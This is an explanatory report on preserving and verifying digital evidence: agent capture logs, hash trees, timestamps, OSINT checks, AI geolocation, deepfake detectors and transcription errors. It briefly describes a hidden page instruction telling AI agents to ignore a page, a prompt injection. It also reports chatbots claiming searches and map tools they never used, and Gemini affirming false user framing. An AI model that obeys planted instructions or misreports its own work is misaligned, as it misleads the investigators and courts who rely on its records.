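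The choice of what to keep is harder to check. The Protocol advises investigators to record the search engines, terms and operators that led them to relevant material, but not every result, because that would be unduly burdensome and prove little. That is sensible for a person taking notes, but an agent's software can log every result automatically. If the agent looked at 200,000 results to find its 10,000 pages, and each log entry takes 500 bytes, the log takes up 100 megabytes. It also proves more than a human's list would, because an agent, unlike a human investigator, can't testify about what it skipped.

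| Minimum record | What it lets an opponent check |
|---|---|
| The raw response, including the server's headers | Whether the agent described the page correctly |
| The address requested, and the final address after any redirect | Which site supplied the content |
| The time, from a synchronized clock | Whether the capture came before or after an edit |
| The account and location used | Why another visitor saw something different |
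| The search terms and search engine | Whether the agent looked for only one side's version of events |
| Items seen but rejected, with the agent's reason | Whether the agent passed over exculpatory pages |

The agent's stated reason for rejecting a page is also model output, and it may not be the real cause. For example, a page's owner could hide an instruction in the page's code telling AI agents to ignore it, and the agent might obey and then record that the page was irrelevant. The address and time are more useful to an opponent than the reason, because they let someone check the page.

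A page that the agent rejected may be gone by the time someone needs to check it. Keeping full copies of every rejected page would solve that, but it would also mean storing personal information about thousands of uninvolved people, and the Protocol advises against collecting more than an investigation needs. A prosecutor who must disclose exculpatory evidence has a good reason to keep the copies under restricted access until the case ends. A newsroom may decide to keep only the address, time and hash. It could then use the hash to confirm a copy that somebody else had saved, but not to recover the page.

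### Proving which server sent a page

One weakness of the raw response as evidence is that the team recorded it, so someone on the team could have invented it.

Even a complete recording of the encrypted connection that browsers mark as secure cannot prove to a third party what a site sent. The site proves its identity by signing part of the opening exchange, but the site and the browser then protect the page with secret keys that they share. The visitor's computer could therefore have encrypted anything that the site could have encrypted with those keys. Auto Archiver can also save a copy of the site's certificate, but this adds little because certificates are public.

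TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, adds an outside *notary* to the connection. The visitor's computer and the notary each hold part of the keys and do the calculations together. The visitor can read the page but cannot make up a response, because it gets the complete keys only after committing to the data it received. The notary, which never sees the readable page, signs a statement about that commitment. The visitor can later reveal the relevant post and keep other details, such as the account's name, hidden.

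This is strong evidence if the notary is independent. If the investigators run the notary themselves, the evidence proves little to the defence, since the two could collude. The joint calculations also take far more data than an ordinary visit, so the method suits a short post better than a long video. The method shows only what the server sent to one visitor.

A signed web archive is weaker evidence than a TLSNotary proof because the signature in a WACZ file comes from whoever made the archive, not from the website. A dishonest signer could invent a page and sign it. PageCrawl supplies further proofs alongside the signature. An unsigned snapshot that the Internet Archive made on the same day may be more persuasive than the team's own signed file, because the Internet Archive has no stake in the case. For most of the 10,000 captures, an independent snapshot is the practical choice. TLSNotary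 makes more sense for the few pages whose owners are likely to deny publishing them.

### Sealing 10,000 captures with one value

The form at the back of the Protocol includes a simple way to seal a collection. The collector lists the hash of every file and then hashes the list. A timestamp on the list's hash covers every file.

However, the team has to produce the whole list to prove that one file was in the collection. For 10,000 captures, that is 320,000 bytes of SHA-256 hashes. Disclosing the list also lets anyone who holds a copy of a sealed file look for its hash and learn that the investigators have the file.

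A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, avoids this. Software joins the hashes of captures 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then does the same with captures 3 and 4, and so on through the collection. It pairs and hashes the new values in the same way until only one, the *root*, is left. With eight captures, someone who has capture 3 needs only three other hashes to check it against the root.

| Value the team supplies | What the checker can then compute |
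|---|---|
| The hash of capture 4 | The value covering captures 3 and 4 |
| The value covering captures 1 and 2 | The value covering captures 1 to 4 |
| The value covering captures 5 to 8 | The root |

If the computed root matches the timestamped root, capture 3 was in the collection and has not changed since. Each additional level doubles the number of captures the tree can hold, from 8,192 at thirteen levels to 16,384 at fourteen, so 10,000 captures need fourteen levels. The proof for any one capture consists of its position in the tree and 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes of hashes, and it keeps the other 9,999 captures private.

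Good software hashes files and pairs of hashes slightly differently, usually by adding a different first byte to each. Otherwise someone could present an intermediate value as though it were a file.

A hash tree cannot show that the team put everything into it, so the agent's search log and its list of rejected items should go into the same tree as the captures. If the team later deletes an embarrassing entry, the log will no longer match the root.

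### Choosing a timestamp

The root is 32 bytes whether it covers one capture or 10,000, so a single timestamp is enough for either. The team can choose among three kinds of timestamp or use all three.

| Kind | Why a court might trust it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timestamp authority | An outside organization signed the hash and time | The court has to accept the operator, its clock and its key |
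| EU qualified timestamp | EU law presumes that the time is accurate | A court outside the EU need not apply the presumption |
| Public blockchain | No single organization can rewrite the record | The time is imprecise, and an expert may have to explain the method |

Most ordinary timestamping authorities follow the RFC 3161 internet standard. Auto Archiver's *Timestamping Enricher* lists six by default, including services of a German research network and Honduras's banking regulator. If all six sign the same list of hashes, a forger would have to compromise all six to backdate it. Timestamps also depend on accurate clocks, and Entrust's *Timestamping Authority overview* describes a product that stops issuing timestamps when its clock error exceeds a set limit.

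A qualified timestamp comes from a provider under official supervision. Wagenpfeil, Kolenda and colleagues (2026) explain in *C2PA and eIDAS 2.0* that EU law presumes such a timestamp to be accurate, so a party that disputes the date in a European court must prove it wrong. The presumption covers only the time and the integrity of the data. They add that a qualified timestamp from Germany must have the same legal force in France or Italy.

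A blockchain is a shared record that many computers hold and extend. *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* recommends using Bitcoin's blockchain for timestamps because conventional timestamping services tend to be centralized, and cumbersome or too expensive for routine use. OpenTimestamps, which Auto Archiver supports, combines hashes from many users in a hash tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin adds a new block of transactions about every ten minutes, but the computer that makes the block sets its time, and the network accepts errors of up to about two hours. A timestamp this coarse can show that the team's collection existed a month before the defendant's arrest, but not that a clip existed five minutes after an explosion.

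### What a late first hash leaves unproved

Suppose the agent saves the warehouse video at 15:10 on 3 March, an hour after the explosion. Nobody hashes it until 24 March, when a lawyer asks for a copy. The team gets a qualified timestamp that afternoon, and the file doesn't change after that.

The timestamp gives no protection for the first 21 days, so an opponent can argue that somebody on the team replaced the video in that time, or that backup software recompressed it. The file's "date modified" is ordinary metadata, so it does little to rebut either claim.

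An independent copy may show that the team's file is unchanged. If the Wayback Machine captured the same video on 3 March and the two files have the same hash, the team's file has not changed since that day. Different hashes would not show whether it had changed, because platforms often compress the same video differently for different visitors. An expert would then have to compare the pictures and sound. If there is no second copy, the court has to rely on testimony from the people who had access to the file and on any access logs the team kept.

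An agent's software can hash each response as it arrives and seal the new captures with a timestamp at regular intervals. If the team seals them once a day, a dishonest member has up to 24 hours to alter a capture and its hash without outside evidence of the change. Hourly sealing cuts that to one hour and takes 24 timestamps a day.

### Renewing timestamps before an algorithm breaks

War-crimes trials may take place decades after the events, and a signature algorithm that is secure today may be broken by then. Once people can forge a timestamping authority's signatures, they can backdate timestamps, and a forgery made in 2046 would then look the same as a genuine timestamp from 2026.

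The remedy is to get a new timestamp for the old one. Suppose the team's first timestamp, from 2026, uses algorithm A, and in 2032 researchers warn that A is weakening. The team hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one from an authority that uses algorithm B. If A breaks in 2036, a forger can produce an A-signed timestamp with a 2026 date, but only the team can show that its timestamp existed in 2032. The team has to renew before A breaks, because a renewal in 2037 would show only that the old timestamp existed by 2037, when it could already have been forged. The team should also save the authority's certificate and revocation records each time, in case the authority closes.

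When a hash function weakens, the team has to rehash all 10,000 captures with a stronger one, build a new tree, and timestamp the new root together with the old evidence. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, sets out both kinds of renewal. SHA-1 shows why rehashing is necessary. In 2017 researchers made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a forger could in principle get a timestamp for a harmless document and later present a different one with the same hash. Entrust still supports SHA-1 for compatibility with older systems, so a lawyer should check which hash function a timestamp uses.

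AI has made these questions more urgent. RSA is a common signature method whose strength depends partly on key length. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that a new technique was practical against 1,024-bit keys, which were already obsolete. Two Google DeepMind agents then repeated the attack, according to Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). One forged signature took the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, down from 1,380. The computation lasted 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the original experiment. Most of the gain came from better code and organization rather than a new way to break RSA.

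The attack requires about 4 billion responses from a service that signs whatever data the forger chooses, which would take 46 days to collect at 1,000 requests a second. DeepMind's agents used a software simulation of such a service. An ordinary timestamp customer can't choose exactly what gets signed, because the authority adds the time to the customer's hash and signs a hash of the whole statement. Someone inside the authority who can send data directly to its signing device might have a better chance of carrying out the attack.

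An authority's retired key may no longer be available for such requests, so a forger would have to find the secret key by factoring. Antipov estimates that this would take 500,000 to 1 million core-years for a 1,024-bit key, or roughly 20 to 40 months on 300,000 cores. A second DeepMind paper proposes sharing the preparatory work among many keys, which in theory cuts the computation for each additional key by a factor of about 30. Nobody has implemented that method. The US standards agency NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to check old ones. A court that receives an old 1,024-bit timestamp should therefore look for a later timestamp that confirms its age.

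Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. According to TechSpot, the September technique lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. This reduces their safety margin but does not make forgery practical.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

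Nobody can tell from this statement whether a particular timestamp is at risk. An evidence team can still list which algorithm each of its timestamps and signatures uses, and renew the important ones now without waiting for details. Renewal under a post-quantum standard would be best, if an authority offers it. Otherwise, the team can add timestamps that use different kinds of mathematics, so a single weakness is less likely to defeat them all.

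Renewing an old timestamp protects it only if nobody could forge it before the renewal, and Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made their discoveries. If a timestamp later turns out to have been signed with an affected algorithm, an opponent may argue that somebody else had found the weakness earlier. An independent copy of the original timestamp would help answer that argument, so the team should deposit one with an outside archive on the day it receives the timestamp.

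## Checking footage that arrives without a trustworthy history

Even if the team preserves the warehouse video carefully, it still has to find out where the clip came from. Most footage of wars and protests reaches investigators with no content credential and often no metadata. *Open-source verification* (OSINT verification) means checking footage against independent sources, such as maps, satellite images, weather records and other footage. It became prominent around the Arab Spring of 2011 and during the Syrian civil war, when reporting in person became too dangerous, according to CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, a set of 2026 interviews with people who do this work.

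### Five checks on the warehouse video

Investigators usually start by looking for the earliest copy of the video. They take still frames from it and run a reverse image search, which looks for images with matching fingerprints, as CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* explains. If a supposedly new fireball appears in a post from last year, they can stop there. If nothing turns up, they have learned much less, because search tools don't cover most private messaging groups.

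The earliest copy of a video is usually the least damaged. After the October 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, newsrooms analysed the same footage and reached conflicting conclusions. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the New York Times visual investigations team, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reposting changes a video's frame rate, so an analyst without the original can miss a detonation.

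The next step is to check the uploader. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends finding out who originally posted a video and whether that person's other posts look dubious. An account that has posted about the town for six years is a more plausible witness than one that opened last week and already claims to have filmed three wars. Platforms sometimes show where an account's operators are. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, used such features to trace pages posing as British and Australian "patriots" to people in Sri Lanka. Ideally, the uploader answers questions about where they stood and sends the original file.

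Investigators work out where footage was filmed (*geolocation*) by matching its landmarks to maps and satellite images. If they have no idea where to look, they start with broad clues. Casapu, the world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate Street View images, told Georgia Tech that roads and electricity poles help to identify the country, and that vegetation, landscape and architecture then narrow the search. The warehouse team already has a claimed location, so it can look there for the video's chimney, roofline and road junction, and then work out where the camera stood.

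Shadows help to establish the time (*chronolocation*). Suppose the town is at 45° north and the sun is highest there at noon. At 14:00 on 3 March, the sun is about 32° above the horizon, and a 6-metre lamp post casts a shadow about 10 metres long towards the north-east. An hour later the shadow is about 13 metres long, so an analyst who can measure it to within a metre can estimate the time to within about 20 minutes. But the sun follows the same path on the same date every year, and again around 10 October, so the same shadows recur. The team needs other clues for the date, such as rain that a weather station recorded, a new billboard, or a building that went up last autumn.

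Finally, the team compares the video with recordings by other people. A clip from another street should show the same smoke column from a different angle. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a camera 700 metres away should record the bang about two seconds after the flash. The team can check whether each clip's delay fits its camera position. The recordings have to be independent, so two crops of one video, or two clips from accounts that one person controls, count as one source.

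| Check | What it could rule out | What a capable forger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest copy | An old explosion with a new caption | Make a new video |
| Uploader | An account whose owner was elsewhere | Rent an established local account |
| Place | A fireball filmed in a quarry | Add a blast to a real picture of the warehouse |
| Time | Footage from the wrong hour or in the wrong weather | Start with a picture from the right hour and copy the weather report |
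| Independent recordings | A blast that looks or sounds different in other people's clips | Generate a second view and post it from another account |

A capable forger could satisfy any single row, but a forger of this video would have had to satisfy all of them quickly. The agent saved the video about an hour after the explosion. Unless the forger knew about the explosion in advance, they would have had only that hour to find a suitable picture, add the blast, match the smoke in genuine clips and get hold of a credible account.

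### How generative AI has changed the work

The checks on place and time mostly test whether the event in a video could have happened as the caption claims. They were also good evidence of whether the video itself was genuine as long as forgers found it hard to imitate a real place. Three staff members of the human rights group WITNESS argue in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* that investigators must now ask these two questions separately. In late 2025, they thought video generators still generally failed to recreate real locations well enough to survive close scrutiny, but expected that to change. Tools that alter real footage already avoid the problem because the location is real.

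WITNESS staff describe a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Iran that Iranian state media circulated in June 2025. It was apparently a recording of a CCTV screen. Fact-checkers matched it to the buildings and to other footage and declared it genuine, and one investigator gave exact coordinates for the two strikes. Specialists in AI detection then found blurred patches, and motorcycles and pedestrians that the blast seemed to affect in unnatural ways. The dispute remained unresolved, and the coordinates could not settle it because nobody denied that the strikes had happened. The WITNESS staff also cite Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison, which major newsrooms had validated, as fabricated footage of a real event.

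The verification trainer Henk van Ess told CJR that the hardest fakes to spot are photographs that are 99% real. A forger might change only the badge on a soldier's uniform or, in the warehouse video, the logo on a truck. The altered clip would have the right place, shadows, smoke and sound, but would lead investigators to the wrong company. Only a second recording of the same truck would be likely to expose the change, so the team should seek corroboration for the detail that matters to the case as well as for the explosion.

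Forgers also fake the material that investigators use for comparison. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times* published before-and-after satellite images of what it called an American radar in Qatar. As Strick recounts, the broadcaster DW traced the location to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that the "before" image was real and the "after" image AI-generated. Other satellite images did show damage at the base from an Iranian attack. Krishna Karra, a Bloomberg journalist, told CJR that many satellite pictures of the Iran war from the Chinese company MizarVision were recoloured or AI-enlarged versions of another provider's images. AI enlargement is a problem for verification because it adds detail that the satellite never recorded.

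People faked satellite images long before generative AI. Strick mentions an example from 2013, in which somebody had edited an image of a Dutch air base to replace a weapons storage area with trees, fields and invented roads. The best test is still to compare an image with one from another provider, but images for comparison have become scarcer. Planet Labs, a satellite company, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. In July, Google added image generation to Google Earth, which let people make fake satellite views, and withdrew it after an outcry.

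Footage from the ground can be scarce too. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said that far less was available from Iran and Gaza than from Syria and Ukraine, partly because people who want to commit abuses now know how investigators use it. Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, described nearly the opposite problem in Gaza, where so much material comes from a small area that it is hard to tell incidents apart. Both can be true of different incidents, and either makes the last of the five checks harder.

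### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dispute over a photograph of the children's graves. Iran's foreign minister shared the photograph at the time of the funerals, a few days after the strike, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora quickly called it AI-generated.

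They had reasons to be suspicious. The Iranian state had spent decades lying about its own abuses, and fakes were circulating. The day before the strike, people had shared a picture of military equipment at a different school, in Isfahan. The picture still had a Google Gemini watermark, and the school and fact-checkers confirmed that it was fabricated, according to *The Fog of AI*. Days after the strike, a picture of the victims' coffins spread on X, and the account behind it later disclosed that it had used AI. None of this was evidence about whether the photograph of the graves was real. People who asked Gemini about that photograph were wrongly told that it showed a mass burial in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake.

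Alimardani and Rigot write that later verification work confirmed the photograph was authentic, and they link to posts by Browne. But the photograph showed only the burials, so investigators needed other evidence to find out what had hit the school and who had fired it. Browne describes his work on the strike in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. Videos appeared on social media within about 30 minutes of each other. After establishing where they were filmed, he could confirm that the same first wave of attacks had hit both the school and the military facility beside it. This pointed to a force that was already attacking military sites in the area. Satellite images then showed that the strikes were very precise, which suggested guided weapons.

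*The Fog of AI* reports that a preliminary US military investigation also concluded that American forces were most likely responsible. This finding carries particular weight because the US had the most to lose by admitting it. The school stood on the grounds of a navy barracks, and precise targeting does not show whether the attackers knew that children were inside. By this stage, the authenticity of the graves photograph hardly affected the question of responsibility, because the videos, the satellite images and the American finding did not depend on it.

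The accusation still did harm. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false claim of fakery only has to create doubt for a while, because verification arrives after people have formed a view. They give an example from April 2024 that is a simple version of the reversal attacks on signed media. Somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and others circulated the altered version as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. An investigator traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

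A genuine recording can also mislead. In May 2025, a video showed people cheering as they waited for food at a US- and Israeli-backed aid site in Rafah. Social media users called it AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was real but was deceptively presented as proof that Palestinians welcomed the operation.

### AI models as verification aids

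Gemini's answer about the graves is consistent with the results of a test that Columbia University's Tow Center ran in 2025. Researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of the 280 queries (5%) produced the correct place, date and photographer, CJR reported. GPT-5, the best of the seven, got just over a quarter of its answers fully right. Every model called at least one real photograph AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six.

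Most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and searched for those words, whereas a reverse image search looks for the image itself. Many photographs fit the same description. One model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one wrecked by shelling in Ukraine. Another saw a "Venice Beach" shirt in a picture of floods in Spain and placed the scene in Venice. Microsoft's Copilot produced a complete but false verification report, with metadata the file did not contain and searches Copilot had not run.

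Models have since become much better at geolocation. Bellingcat has tested them repeatedly on its staff's own photographs. In August 2025 it scored 24 models from 0 to 10 on 20 pictures, and Google's AI Mode did best, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini-high. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, ran a harder test in October 2026, asking for a single set of coordinates for each of 52 photographs that nobody had published online.

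Two other tests appeared that autumn. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on 6,000 Flickr photographs, without search tools or location data. The Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) tried six models and tools on ten of its employees' photographs from ten countries and published the results in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026).

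| Test | Photographs | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 6,000 | Median error of 37 km, with 24% of photographs placed within 1 km |
| Postma and Ramalho, October 2026 | 52 | Several models placed at least 10 within 1 km, and the top models placed over half within 25 km |
| 澎湃新闻, November 2026 | 10 | Median error of 0.39 km, with 6 photographs placed within 1 km |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the photographs differed in difficulty and some of the models could search the web. The last test was tiny, and The Paper ran it only once. Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability, because the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km. But that figure comes from a different set of images, which the players could pan and move through. Postma and Ramalho agree that the best models can narrow down a location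 faster than a person under some conditions, but they found none close to perfect at identifying the exact spot.

Evidence usually needs an exact location. An error of 37 km is impressively small for a random holiday picture, but too large to establish which of two nearby warehouses blew up. But a person can quickly check a location that a model suggests. If the model suggests a street, an investigator can look on a satellite image for a chimney visible in the footage, but can't check a bare verdict that the video "looks authentic" in the same way.

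Small changes to a question or picture can also lead a model to give a wrong answer. In tests by WITNESS staff, Gemini identified a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that the picture showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini confirmed this and added supporting detail. The staff also edited a photograph of a burnt-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, to make it look intact, and added a false timestamp from three months after the fire. Gemini cited the shadows and street activity as support for the false time, and mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the building still looked like that. An investigator should therefore leave the claimed place and date out of the first question, and verify any timestamp in the picture separately.

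A model's description of its own work is not a record of what it did. 澎湃新闻 found that models reported using map tools they may not have been able to access. After the test, ChatGPT wrote that it had not actually run a terrain match in Google Earth.

AI is more useful when it searches a large collection and people check what it finds. Early in the Gaza war, the New York Times used a model to compare satellite images of areas that Israel had designated safe. The model identified more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. A reporter then checked every one to exclude old craters and objects such as water towers, Browne told the Reuters Institute. The reporter checked only what the model had flagged and could not catch craters it had missed, so the count was a reliable minimum.

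### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

A *deepfake detector* is software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file. Some detectors look for tiny patterns in the noise of an image or the motion between frames. Others use a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both pictures and text, to judge whether the scene makes sense.

Deepfake detectors do very well on standard laboratory collections, with scores as high as 99.6%. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) tested current detectors on a new collection drawn from more than 50,000 clips, which included material from TikTok and YouTube and covered 26 forgery techniques, and their performance fell sharply. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier benchmark of deepfakes shared on social media during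 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half of their AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a nearly perfect detector would have done little better than guess. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that these results were markedly below the accuracy vendors advertise.

Deepfakes are harder to detect in video than in still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media. A few commercial tools did fairly well on images, but several tools that handled images reasonably well were much worse on video. It concluded that detectors from universities and governments were not ready for direct real-world use.

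*Reality Perception Gap* (2026), a November study of video detectors, helps explain why, and its findings suggest that the warehouse clip would be hard to test. When platforms repeatedly re-encode a video, they erase the faint noise that distinguishes generated footage from real footage and replace it with compression marks that both share. After 20 simulated rounds, real and generated frames were almost indistinguishable at that level. Some detectors also mistake ordinary camera faults for signs of AI, such as when a phone hunts for focus or its sensor distorts fast movement.

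Detectors that reason about the scene missed substantially more fakes in CCTV footage and in videos of war, crime, accidents or disasters. Real footage of this kind is also blurry and chaotic, so a poor-quality fake looks normal. The warehouse video is a reposted phone clip of an explosion, so it is exposed to all three problems.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an organization receives 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake. It uses a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips.

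| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged clips (32%) are fakes. The detector classifies 90% of all clips correctly, but real clips are so common that the tenth it wrongly flags outnumber the fakes it catches. An organization that rejected every flagged clip would discard 95 genuine recordings along with the 45 fakes.

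This detector is also better than any commercial system was on the 2024 social-media material. If compression reduced its catch rate to 60% and raised its false-flag rate to 30%, it would flag 315 clips, and only 30 of them (under 10%) would be fakes. The organization would then learn very little from a flag, since 5% of all the clips are fake.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two detectors made errors independently and both had the original 90% and 10% rates, about 50 clips would get two flags, and 81% of those would be fakes. But if both respond to the same compression marks or the same shaky focus, the second flag adds little evidence.

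When detectors wrongly flag real footage as fake, people who want to discredit it can use the result. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* reports that people have used technical-looking analyses to cast doubt on authentic material. Someone with no technical skill can do this by running a genuine clip through several detectors and publishing only a false flag. With ten detectors, each with an independent 10% chance of a false flag, the chance of getting at least one is 65%. A forger can also keep adjusting a fake until a public detector passes it. Anyone who relies on a detector result should therefore disclose every detector they tried and every version of the file they tested.

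A detector is most useful for deciding what to examine first. In the original example, the organization can spend its limited staff time on the 140 flagged clips, about one in three of which is fake, instead of on all 1,000, where one in 20 is fake. Staff still need to remember that the 860 clips that passed include five fakes.

A flag is also stronger evidence of a fake if there was already good reason to doubt the clip. Suppose investigators set aside 100 clips because the uploader or the shadows look suspicious, and half are fake. The same detector would flag 50 clips, and 45 of those (90%) would be fake. This assumes the detector is no more likely to make mistakes on clips that people find suspicious.

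A detector's result on a single disputed clip can count as evidence if somebody has measured the detector's error rates on material with similar compression and subject matter, and if an expert can point to the part of the picture that caused the flag. If a detector flags the warehouse video, the team should ask the uploader for the original file, test that, and compare the flagged area with another person's recording. If the detector passes the video, the team still has to do the five checks.

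## Transcribing and translating recorded speech

The investigators recorded the 40 hours of interviews themselves, so they have little reason to doubt where the audio came from, and the risk comes from turning it into text.

### How speech recognition works, and why it invents text

Older speech recognition software converted recordings into text using separate parts for identifying speech sounds, matching them to written characters and choosing likely words. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that modern systems do all of this in one model, which developers train on years' worth of audio with matching transcripts. The model learns how words sound and which words usually follow one another, and it writes the text that best fits both.

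Speech recognition systems can use the likelihood of different words to fill in one that a slamming door half covers, but this causes errors when nobody is speaking. Many systems generate text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. Silence or engine noise provides almost no information about words, so these systems can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a grounding failure, meaning that the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript.

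A human transcriber who can't make out a word can write "unintelligible", but transcription software may guess. Harrington and colleagues found 69 passages in their recordings that they could not reliably interpret. The system they tested wrote words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

### Why the error rate hides the errors that matter

Developers usually report a *word error rate*. They compare the transcript with a careful human transcript, count the wrong, missing and extra words, and divide that total by the number of words in the human version. If a witness said "I didn't see the truck leave", which is six words, one wrong word would give an error rate of one in six, or about 17%.

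| Error | What the transcript contains | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | I did see the truck leave | 17% | Reverses the testimony |
| Omission | I didn't see truck leave | 17% | None |
| Invention | I didn't see the truck leave, yes | 17% | Adds a "yes" that the witness never said |
| Wrong speaker | The right words under the interviewer's name | 0% | Removes the witness's denial |

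Omitting the word "not" is just as serious. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, gives the example of "I did not do it" becoming "I did do it". In a transcript of 360,000 words, that error raises the word error rate by about 0.0003 percentage points.

The best systems on a public leaderboard had a word error rate of about 4.4% in late November 2026, according to Harrington and colleagues. At that rate, a transcript of the team's 40 hours of recordings would contain about 16,000 errors, and the rate does not show which of them change the meaning.

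### The 2023 tests of Whisper

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system that many other products now use. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then reviewed those by hand.

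The researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. They judged 38% of these transcripts harmful because the invented text described violence, included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a video presenter. When one speaker described a boy who took an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and a number of killings. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Whisper was more likely to invent text when recordings had longer stretches of silence.

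The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invention that came out the same way twice. Whisper then improved, and in December 2023 only 12 of the 187 segments still produced inventions. The researchers found none when they ran those segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected the segments because Whisper failed on them, which made the other systems look better.

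### What tests of newer systems show

Later research found the same problem in other companies' products. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people compare 3,611 segments of earnings calls with transcripts from four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia systems. All seven systems invented text, at rates ranging from 21% to 44% of the segments. The researchers chose difficult audio on which the systems disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

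Transcription systems still sometimes produce text from recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer systems, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, on files of noise, and they produced text for 25% to 29% of the files. An experimental system designed to recognize uncertain audio did so for only 4.5%, so better design can reduce the problem.

Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on about 43,000 short recordings. In one collection, everyone read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine systems. The most accurate system got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for white speakers. On Indian-accented speech, one version of Whisper added almost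 10 words for every 100 spoken, while five newer systems built on large language models added about 3 or fewer.

Plausible substitutions may be a bigger problem for the team than inventions. Harrington and colleagues used a modified version of Whisper to transcribe 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, who spoke into good microphones in a quiet room. About 10% of the transcript was wrong. Just over a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the real words. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Their counts imply about 210 such errors in 65 minutes of speech, or about three a minute. The team's 40 hours would contain over 7,000 at that rate, though pauses and clearer speakers would lower the number.

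Police recordings are even harder to transcribe. In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested three systems on Baltimore police radio, and the best had an average word error rate of 48%. It tended to miss the numbers that make up officers' radio codes. A Whisper-based system in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) had a word error rate of 32% on body-camera audio, although the sample contained only 484 words. Using AI to clean up the sound before transcription made the errors worse. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) adds that body cameras may record civilians less clearly than officers, and that overlapping speech reduces accuracy in the tense encounters that supervisors most want to review.

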